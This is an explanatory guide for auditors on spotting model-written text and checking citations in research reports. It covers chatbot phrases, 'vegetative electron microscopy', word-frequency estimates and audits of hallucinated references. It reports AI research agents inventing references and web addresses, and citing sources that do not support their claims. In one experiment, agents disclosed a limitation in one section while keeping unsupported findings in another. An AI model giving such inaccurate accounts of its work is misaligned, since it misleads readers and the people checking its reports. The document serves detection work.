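Authors sometimes paste a chatbot's reply into a paper without deleting the parts addressed to them. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* describes articles that contain the sentence "I don't have access to real-time data". *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* notes that journals have retracted some papers with copied chatbot text.

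A sentence like this is much stronger evidence of model use than an adjective that models overuse, because a human author would hardly ever write it. The auditor still has to read the surrounding text to rule out false positives, since some of the articles Popular Science checked were studies of AI that quoted chatbots.

Leftover sentences also show how little checking a paper received. Other software leaves similar traces. The Screener also looks for "Error! Reference source not found.", probably a Microsoft Word message, and finds it in 13,757 papers. Authors and editors presumably missed the message in all of them, but a broken cross-reference doesn't suggest that the results are false.

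The content of a leftover sentence can matter more than its presence. If a report states that the model has no access to current data but then gives this month's prices, the auditor should check the prices first. The agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment similarly disclosed a limitation in one section and kept the unsupported findings in another.

Most authors who use a model delete such sentences, so this check misses most model-written text. Researchers estimating how common model use is count ordinary words instead. One of them, Andrew Gray, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing*) that counts of words like "intricate" and "meticulous" indicate the scale better than obvious chatbot phrases do.

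### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Fluent models can also write a nonsensical technical term if it was in their training text. The best-documented example is "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a real technique. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them read across the gap between two columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy".

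The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through a separate translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues think the most likely source is Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that developers use to train models.

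This shows that the models had learned the phrase, but it doesn't show how often they would use it in a new paper without such a prompt. Newer models may behave differently, especially if their training text includes articles about the mistake.

A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym reported the phrase on PubPeer in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Alexander Magazinov, one of the researchers behind the Screener, then found it in several other papers, and the Screener now searches for it. Springer Nature retracted the paper the chemist noticed, whose title matched an advertisement for authorship. Elsevier at first defended a different paper, saying the phrase was short for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", although the material was bacterial cellulose. Elsevier later issued a correction.

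By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Some are older than GPT-3, so the phrase doesn't prove that a model wrote the text. It is stronger evidence that nobody who understood electron microscopy had read the paper carefully.

An auditor who meets an unfamiliar method should look for a textbook or a methods paper that explains it. Repeating a question won't expose a wrong term that a model has learned, and searching for the term may not help either, because the search will return published papers that use it.

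### Excess vocabulary

Models also overuse some perfectly good words. The excess-vocabulary method measures this across a large collection of papers by comparing a word's actual frequency with the frequency expected from earlier trends.

Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, give a simple version. They fit a straight line to a word's frequency from 2015 to 2021, extend the line to later years, and divide the observed frequency by the predicted one. They also measure how much more often models use the word when they rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT. With a single model, if r is the observed ratio, k is the model's frequency divided by the human frequency and η is the share of text that the model processed, then

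r ≈ (1 − η) + ηk, and so η ≈ (r − 1)/(k − 1).

Suppose models use a word three times as often as people do, and the word now appears 1.5 times as often as the old trend predicts. The estimated share is then 0.5/2, or 25%. One word gives a poor estimate because its frequency can change for other reasons, such as a new research topic. Geng and colleagues therefore combine many words and several models.

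*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) tracks a shorter list of 12 words. In PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, forms of "underscore" appeared in 3.6% of papers in 2022 and about 20% in 2024. The words also began to appear together. The correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" in full texts rose from 0.032 in 2022 to 0.449 in 2024, which is hard to explain if each word became fashionable on its own. However, Kousha and Thelwall chose five of the 12 words partly because their use jumped in 2024, so the rise in those five is not independent evidence.

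Estimates of the overall share have risen over time. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* concludes that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a biomedical database. In a 2026 *PNAS* article, Siler analysed the full texts of 7.3 million articles from four publishers and scored them on 228 words whose use had risen sharply after 2022. By this measure, 57% of articles from 2025 showed some influence from language models, up from 12% in 2023. The influence ranged from slight changes in wording to almost entirely model-written articles.

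The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one is a minimum for abstracts and the other covers full articles, which are longer and so more likely to contain a marker word. Both are estimates for large collections, so they don't identify which papers a model helped to write. An honest author may use a marker word such as "pivotal" out of personal preference.

### Why marker words fade

A list of marker words soon goes out of date. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) examined more than a million abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. "Delve" and "intricate" became less common from about April 2024, just after researchers had publicly linked them to ChatGPT. The use of "significant", another word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, kept rising. That word was already common in scientific writing, and the paper that identified it as a marker had attracted less attention.

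Geng and Trotta think authors began to avoid the notorious words, either by editing the output or by changing their instructions. The decline started too early to be mainly due to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the cause other researchers had suggested. Avoiding the words is also easy. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini not to use four of them, it used them less but didn't drop them completely.

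Geng and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Some now often use "via" and "beyond" in titles, and most use "the" and "of" less often than people do. The word "together" first became rarer in real abstracts and then more common, probably because older models use it less than people do and newer models use it more. An auditor who relies on a word list from 2024 will miss much recent model text and may mostly catch people who use the listed words themselves.

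Automatic classifiers can use more features than a short list of words, but they also struggle with individual texts. Geng and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish between several models and human authors, and these misclassified real abstracts as model output about 20% of the time or more. Geng and Trotta also tested Binoculars, a leading detector, which gave similar scores to original abstracts and model-revised versions. They suggest that it may be impossible to detect model use accurately in a single text.

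### Model use and false claims

Even a perfect detector would show only that someone had used a model. Kousha and Thelwall report that about 80% of acknowledgements of ChatGPT in academic papers are for editing and proofreading, which many authors need because English is not their first language. Their method can't distinguish text a model generated from text it edited, or from the writing of people who have picked up its style.

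Siler's estimate shows that a style flag is weak evidence of fabrication. Suppose that 3% of articles contain fabricated results and 57% show traces of a model. Even if every fabricated article showed these traces, only 0.03/0.57, or about 5%, of the articles with traces would be fabricated. That share would be lower if some fabricators wrote their own text. Siler also found more of the marker vocabulary at lower-ranked institutions than at elite universities, so treating it as a sign of fraud would cast more suspicion on researchers at lower-ranked institutions and could lead to false accusations.

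Style can still help an auditor decide what to read closely, because a model may change a claim while polishing the sentence. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models essays people wrote in 2021, along with expert feedback. The models significantly changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. In a research paper, such an edit might turn "was associated with" into "reduced", which changes a correlation into a causal claim. If the author has kept an earlier draft, comparing it with the final version is a better check than counting adjectives.

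An auditor checking a report from an AI research agent already knows that a model wrote it, so marker words add no information. Leftover sentences and nonexistent methods are still worth looking for because they can lead directly to a claim that has no basis.

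## Checking that the cited works exist

An auditor can look up a reference without understanding its subject, and free software can automate much of the lookup. This is a hard-constraint check, since a cited work must exist whoever wrote the report. Interpreting the results is harder, because a missing match doesn't prove that a reference is hallucinated, meaning that a model invented the work it cites. An unmatched reference is one that a database search fails to find, and it may be genuine but badly formatted or missing from the databases.

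### Phantom references before language models

Before language models, a reference that matched no real work was usually a damaged version of a real one. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), describes the usual errors, such as misspelled names or a wrong year, journal or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). Authors spread these errors by copying from one another's reference lists. According to Nair, who writes for the editing company Enago, Simkin and Roychowdhury found a misprinted citation that had spread 78 times. They concluded that authors copy roughly 70–90% of citations from other papers' lists.

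A human fraudster has little reason to invent a source, because real papers are easy to find and cite. A model working from memory picks probable names, title words and page numbers, and nothing ensures that they belong to the same paper. Checking that cited works exist carries over well to models because they cite nonexistent works far more often than people did.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, looked for hallucinated references in computing-education papers published since 2021. They confirmed 30, all in papers from 2025 and 2026.

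### The matching procedure

The auditor first extracts every reference, preferably from the LaTeX or Word file, because extraction from a PDF often introduces errors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an audit with such errors. The first version reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be resolved. İlter then reread the bibliographies from the LaTeX files and found that none of the 939 supposed phantom citations was fabricated. One fault was a search pattern that captured extra text after the end of a DOI, which made valid DOIs appear dead.

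The original program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check (0.14%), and nine of them were in those 16 papers. An auditor should therefore compare the number of extracted references with the number in the document before looking at any flags.

Next, a program splits each reference into authors, title, journal or conference, year and DOI. The auditor should keep the original text, because the program will search for the wrong title if it cuts the title in the wrong place.

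The third step is to look up the title and the DOI in several databases. Crossref holds the records that publishers register with their DOIs, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover most fields, and PubMed covers biomedicine. The identifier has to lead to the work with the cited title. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, when asked for references, gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

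Titles seldom match character for character, so programs measure how similar they are. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, use

similarity = 1 − d / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where |s₁| and |s₂| are the lengths of the two titles and d is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. They accept a match at 0.9 or above. For an 80-character title, this allows eight changes, enough for a typing error or a different dash.

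A title match still leaves the authors to check. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, combine similarity scores from 0 to 100 for the title (sₜ), authors (sₐ) and journal (sⱼ):

S = 0.60 sₜ + 0.25 sₐ + 0.15 sⱼ.

Their program labels a reference "verified" if S is at least 80, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. A reference with a real title and entirely false authors scores between 60 and 75, so the program labels it "partial" rather than "likely hallucinated". If the program fails to extract any authors, it uses the title score in place of the author score and labels the same reference "verified". Auditors using such a tool should therefore read the separate scores as well as the label.

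In a test on 100 known fakes, the program labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and six "verified". The author score differed most between the fakes the program caught and those it passed. But another company's software had flagged these fakes before people confirmed them, so the test probably leaves out those that are hardest for software to spot. In İlter's study, nine of the 13 fabricated references attached the subject of a real work to invented authors and an altered title or venue, and automatic author comparison flagged only two of the nine.

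Comparing authors also raises false alarms. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data was wrong, for example listing "Chesñevar" as "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variants.

The fourth step is to search the web for works missing from the databases, such as government reports, software manuals and articles in small journals. AI-written research reports often cite web pages instead of papers. To check these, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) first requests the page and, if the address is dead, looks for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the model probably invented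 the address, although the archive doesn't hold every page. Some live sites block automatic requests, so an error code alone doesn't show that an address is dead.

The last step is to check the remaining references by hand. The *Nature* journalists tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked through the cited journal's archives. They called a reference invalid only if it was missing there too, and marked it unclear if they couldn't check.

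The auditor should find the work and not just a database entry for it, because databases now contain entries for works that don't exist. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from a 2024 conference. The conference had published no such paper, but at least two real papers cited it. An author who copied that entry would have cited a nonexistent work even without using a model.

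### One fake reference, field by field

Naddaf and Quill reproduce a reference that a model generated during a 2025 study. Almost every part of it is plausible.

| Field | What the reference gives | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| First author | J. L. Schleider | A real researcher who has published on single-session interventions for teenagers |
| Co-authors | M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz | Both have published with Schleider |
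| Title | "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | No such article, although the authors have used some of these words in real titles |
| Journal and volume | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, 2022 | A real journal, and a plausible volume for that year |
| Pages | 351–378 | Plausible for that volume |
| DOI | Begins "10.1146/annurev-clinpsy" | Leads to no publication, but starts like the journal's genuine DOIs |

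A specialist might be easier to fool than an outsider here, because Schleider is the person one would expect to write this review. Checking each field separately wouldn't help much either, since only the title and the DOI fail.

The dead DOI is the quickest sign of fabrication to find, but a citation to a real article can contain a mistyped DOI. A title search that finds nothing is stronger evidence. The contents page of volume 18 should show whether the article exists, because a real article would be listed there. This check works well for a prominent journal with a complete online archive, but if a regional journal has no archive, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the article exists.

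Other references are real ones with errors introduced by a model, though similar errors occurred before language models existed. Guillaume Cabanac, who runs the Problematic Paper Screener, learned in early 2026 that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of his 2021 preprint on tortured phrases, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that a language model had suggested the corrupted citation, and the journal corrected it.

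Hybrids with a real title and false authors are harder to catch. Denny and colleagues found a reference with the correct title, conference and DOI of a 2023 paper on AI code generation, but it was attributed to three prominent researchers who had not written it. A search by title or DOI would have found a match. Of the 30 hallucinated references in their study, 13 seemed to be complete inventions and 17 were hybrids, all with at least some false authors.

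### How many reach publication

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. SSRN covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

Their first title search left 4.9% of the references unmatched. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers citing a work with that title. The second rule would let through a fake reference that several papers had already copied.

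Some references had always gone unmatched because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues used the share of these references, which was fairly stable until late 2022, as a baseline and attributed only the later excess to language models. In simplified form, if u₀ is the unmatched rate before 2023 and u is the rate now, the hallucinated share of all references is about u − u₀. For example, if the baseline is 0.5% and the current rate is 0.8%, about 0.3% of all references are hallucinated, or three in eight of the unmatched ones. The method can't be used to identify which unmatched references are hallucinated.

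The table gives their estimates for August 2025. The last two columns show how many percentage points the share of papers with few or many unmatched references grew by over the study period.

| Source | Hallucinated share of references | Hallucinated references that month | Papers with up to 10% unmatched | Papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | +3.6 | +0.10 |
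| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | +1.5 | +0.17 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | +7.4 | +2.02 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | +1.4 | +0.02 |

If the trends continued to December, the four sources gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that automated tools for searching the literature and writing citations may explain the delay.

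The estimate depends on the baseline staying constant. If references became harder to match after 2022 for another reason, such as a growing habit of citing obscure sources, the method would count the additional unmatched references as hallucinations. However, the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of model use (a correlation of 0.44), which supports hallucination as the explanation. The method also misses hybrids because it checks only titles, so it would have matched the 17 that Denny and colleagues found.

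As the last two columns show, most of the growth came from papers with a few bad references among many good ones. This makes spot checks unreliable. If two of a paper's 40 references are fake and an auditor checks ten at random, the chance of missing both is (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or about 56%.

Publication in a journal doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

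### Why the *Lancet* audit found far fewer

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues also found a sharp rise in fabricated references, but a much smaller total, in an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026 and identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to HealthDay (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

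Topaz says in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. One paper had 18 out of 30. Both audits suggest that affected papers usually contain only a few fabricated references.

Zhao and colleagues covered more sources, but this explains little of the difference. Their estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone was 8,140, twice the *Lancet* audit's total for more than three years. The audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025, which would be roughly 340 a month at its average of about 66,000 papers a month.

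The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the 125.6 million it had extracted. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so a fake could enter the audit only if it carried a real paper's identifier, which the model might have supplied or a publisher's software might have added by mistake. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article argued that the most blatant fakes were probably among the excluded references, and cited a 2025 materials-science paper, outside PubMed, with at least nine apparently invented references, one of them attributed to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

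The two audits also count different things. Topaz and his co-authors classified individual references, and rejected one only if its identifier led to a different work and no database had its title. Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess without judging individual references. The *Lancet* total from Topaz's team is best read as a minimum, and Zhao's larger total as an estimate that could be too high or too low. Topaz's count is also uncertain because his team used AI to separate fabrications from formatting errors. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the team had tested this step on 500 records but given too little detail about its methods.

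*Nature*'s own investigation also suggests that the *Lancet* audit missed many cases. The journalists and a company called Grounded AI examined more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and confirmed an invalid reference in 65 of them, or roughly one in 60. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications would contain one. The sample covered all subjects, so the comparison with the *Lancet* audit's biomedical papers is only approximate. But the journalists checked only the 100 most suspicious publications by hand, so the sample probably contained more cases.

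The measured rate also depends on what counts as a hallucinated reference. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong, but ignores wrong years and venues. By that standard, about one in 20 papers at two leading computer-science conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two likely hallucinated references.

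### How often a flag is right

Of the 100 publications that Grounded AI's software ranked as most suspicious, 65 had at least one invalid reference. In 22, the flagged references pointed to genuine publications. The other 13 remained unclear, some because they cited regional journals in languages other than English and others because the errors could easily have been made by people. The software failed to recognise some genuine references because of how the journal had formatted them. Flags further down the ranking would presumably be wrong more often.

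Sakai and colleagues show how quickly the accuracy falls. They extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers at three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They looked up those that seemed to cite work from these conferences or from arXiv, and 2,950 papers had at least one that their program couldn't match. They checked these papers by hand and confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295 (10%).

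| Unmatched references in the paper | Papers flagged | Papers with a confirmed fake | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14.4% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 40.7% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 42 | 85.7% |

Several unmatched references in one paper are a strong warning sign, since random matching errors seldom cluster. But an auditor who investigated only papers with four or more unmatched references would miss 236 of the 295 affected papers. For a single report, checking every unmatched reference by hand makes more sense.

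The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common fake citations are. The same program flagged 1,035 papers from 2024, of which 20 (about 2%) had a confirmed fake, and 1,915 from 2025, of which 275 (about 14%) did. The share rose largely because fakes had become more common.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference themselves and found problems in 33, including wrong DOIs, mismatched authors, and works they couldn't find.

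| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

These figures are for documents in which almost a third of the references had problems. If only three in 1,000 did, and RefChecker made errors at the same rates, it would flag those three along with about 500 genuine references.

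Yet when Russinovich and colleagues, who developed RefChecker, used it on whole conferences, they usually found that fewer than 1% of references were hallucinated, so it can't have rejected half of the genuine references there. The difference is probably that they searched the web again for every unresolved reference and ignored minor discrepancies, while Badalova and Mayr seem to have counted a wider range of warnings. An auditor should do the same as Russinovich and colleagues, and set aside warnings about years and venues until it is clear whether the cited work exists. One of their conference scans cost about $0.04 per paper.

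Asking a chatbot is a poor way to check whether a reference is real. In the CiteAudit benchmark, GPT-5.2 detected many fakes but also rejected nearly half of the genuine citations, according to The Decoder.

Even a careful search can miss real works. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had a model search the web for 75 references that three databases had failed to match. Eight of them (10.7%) were real.

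### How often current models invent references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues showed 26 models passages from biomedical papers, each with one reference removed, and asked them to supply the missing reference without web search. In 35.3% of responses, the five models released in 2026 gave a reference that matched no indexed paper. In 31.8%, they gave a reference that was correct in every field.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, 10.2%, mainly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. GPT-5.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of responses but got every field right in only 48.1%. When a model found a real paper, its most common mistake was to give the correct first author and invent the others, so an auditor who checks only the first author's name will miss many errors.

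GPT-5.5 did better on an easier task, where it could choose works it knew well instead of having to supply a reference on one particular point to fill a gap in a passage. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave it the title and abstract of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, again without search. At the low reasoning setting, 78.3% of the references were confirmed in databases and 12.4% had no acceptable match. At the high setting, 84.8% were confirmed and 6.8% had no acceptable match. The remaining references at both settings were possible matches.

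All ten models in Naser's study invented more references when he asked for recent work than for foundational work. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess at facts that rarely appear in their training text, since new papers appear there little or not at all. Recent papers are also the most likely to be missing from databases, so an unmatched reference from the past year needs a particularly careful manual search.

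Search helps, but the available tests cover older models. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test in cardiology, found no invented references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh entry, so an auditor who checked only the start of those lists would have missed them.

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), models from mid-2025 fabricated only 3% of 641 references, but 64% had errors in their details. ChatGPT Deep Research, an agent that searches the web over many steps, fabricated none. *GhostCite* (2026) found that between 14% and 95% of citations were invalid across 13 models, and that online search had no consistent effect. A model that can search may still write some references from memory, which could explain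 why the two papers' results on search differ.

Models also appear to make up web addresses. Rao and colleagues tested ten models and agents with search, mostly from 2025 or earlier, and found that 3–13% of the cited addresses had probably never existed. Google's deep research agent had the highest rate, 13.3%, and OpenAI's had 3.5%. Four other OpenAI models had apparently made up every dead address they cited, since none had an archived copy.

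Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests addresses and let them correct their own citations. For GPT-5.1, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ended below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. Developers can easily build such a tool into a research agent. The agent's reference list will then usually pass this check, even if the agent invented its results or the sources do not support its claims.

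## Checking what the real references are used for

A cited work can exist and still not support the claim it is cited for. It may make a different claim or concern another subject, or its journal may have withdrawn it. The tools that Badalova and Mayr tested compare titles, authors and identifiers, so they would not flag a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch in May 2026 that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a "bigger and more important problem" than invented ones. "We are far from being able to even detect them," he said.

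An auditor can identify retracted papers from the reference list alone. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer because a person or program has to read the source.

### Retracted papers and hijacked journals

The Problematic Paper Screener's "Feet of Clay" detector finds papers that cite retracted work. One of its reports lists the papers that cite a retracted *Nature* article on diagnosing cancer from microbes in blood and tissue. The article has more than 750 citations. For an unpublished report, an auditor can compare the references' DOIs with a retraction database or use bibCheck, an online tool that flags retracted and nonexistent references.

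A report may cite a retracted paper without relying on it, for example to criticise it. The report may also have been finished before the journal retracted the paper. The auditor should read the retraction notice, since a journal can retract a paper over an authorship dispute that doesn't affect the findings.

A model could easily cite retracted work without anyone intending it. Its training text may include the original paper and hundreds of articles that repeat the findings, but only a few that mention the retraction. A search tool may also return an old copy of the paper without the retraction notice.

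A hijacked journal is a fraudulent website that takes the name of a real journal and charges authors to publish on the site. The Screener's "Citejacked" detector flags papers that cite such journals. An auditor can also follow the reference and compare the site's address with the real journal's. A model that searches the web could cite a hijacked journal because the page looks like a journal article. Some authors who publish on these sites are victims of the fraud, so the auditor should look for better evidence of the cited finding before rejecting it.

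### Citation rings and sneaked references

A citation ring is a group of authors or journals that cite one another to raise their citation counts. Investigators look for pairs that exchange far more citations than their size would predict. If one journal's articles contain 1,000 references, and a second journal receives 2% of all citations in the field, about 20 of those references should go to the second journal. A count of 300 would need an explanation, which may be innocent, since researchers in a small specialty have few other people to cite.

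Models could produce a pattern like a citation ring's without any agreement between authors. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) summarises an audit by Yang of more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. The providers differed in which sources they cited, but their citations were concentrated in similar ways. So twenty reports from one model might cite the same few works because its search engine ranks them highly. A model could also repeat a real ring's citations, because inflated citation counts make the ring's papers look important.

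An auditor with a single report can check whether each citation belongs where it appears, but can't test for a citation ring. Software is not yet a good substitute for reading. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* that most current detectors rely on text similarity or on unusual patterns in the citation network, and do poorly at relating a citation's context to its place in that network.

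Sneaked references appear in the metadata that a publisher registers for an article but not in the article itself. Databases that count citations from the metadata then credit works that the article doesn't cite. An investigator can find sneaked references by comparing the registered reference list with the printed one. A model that only writes the article's text can't add them, because the publisher submits the metadata.

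AI research tools do something similar when they list sources that they never cite. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI search and research systems on 303 questions. You.com's research agent left 66.3% of its listed sources uncited and GPT-5 with web search left 51.7%, while GPT-5's deep research mode cited all of its sources. Perhaps the software lists the pages it retrieved, which requires no intent to mislead, but the uncited sources make a report look better supported than it is. An audit checklist in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) therefore includes confirming that the body of the report cites every listed reference.

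### How often people misquote their sources

People also cite papers for claims the papers don't contain. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical texts with the sources cited for them. The studies covered 32,074 quotations published from 1984 to 2022, counting any statement attributed to a source as a quotation.

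An estimated 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, in which the source seriously differs from the claim or doesn't support it at all, made up 8.0% of quotations. In one, a paper claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor error, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

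The error rate has not measurably improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) gave a higher estimate, 25.4%, mostly because some studies counted references instead of quotations. This inflates the rate because authors often cite the same reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas adjusted the older studies for this, the estimate fell to 17.0%.

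Rates vary widely around the average, and another study could plausibly find one anywhere from 5% to 46%. The total also counts some secondary quotations as errors, such as citing a review for a finding that first appeared elsewhere. Someone grading an AI report would probably accept many of these.

### Checking one claim against its source

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a long report to test automated graders. One altered sentence described the Taylor series as a finite sum used to approximate functions near a point, and cited an online calculus textbook.

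The auditor first works out which statements the citation covers. Here it covers one sentence, but a citation at the end of a paragraph may apply to the whole paragraph or only to its last sentence. The auditor then splits the sentence into separate claims, which here are that a Taylor series has a finite number of terms and that people use it to approximate functions near a point. Each claim should keep its dates, units and conditions, because a source that reports fewer deaths among patients over 65 doesn't show fewer deaths among all patients.

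Next, the auditor finds the relevant passage, in this case the textbook's definition, and reads the text around it. The auditor should search the whole source, not just the abstract. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that giving an automated grader only the start of a passage raises the apparent error rate several-fold.

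The last step is to grade the sentence. The textbook defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum, so it contradicts the first claim, and the sentence fails even if the second claim is correct. If the report had said "infinite" but the textbook didn't mention approximation, the sentence would be partly supported. It would be fully supported only if the textbook backed both claims. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, adds a fourth grade, "insufficient material", which is the right one if the auditor can't open the book, since a missing source doesn't contradict the sentence.

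A check for relevance alone would have passed this citation because the textbook does discuss Taylor series.

When a cited source doesn't support a claim, another source in the same report may. Goo and colleagues describe a sentence about attacks that reveal leaks of sensitive information. The cited passage said only that developers train certain word representations on potentially sensitive data, but another passage available to the model described such an attack, so the sentence could stay with a corrected citation. This was the less common outcome. Most of the claims that their citations really didn't support had no support in any other available passage.

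### How often AI citations support the text

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents on questions from a set of 130. A program checked whether each link worked, and another model judged whether the page was on the right topic and supported the claim. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
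|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An auditor who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages therefore learns little about whether those pages support the claims. But two strict rules in the test probably lowered the scores. The grader failed a citation when uncertain, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it.

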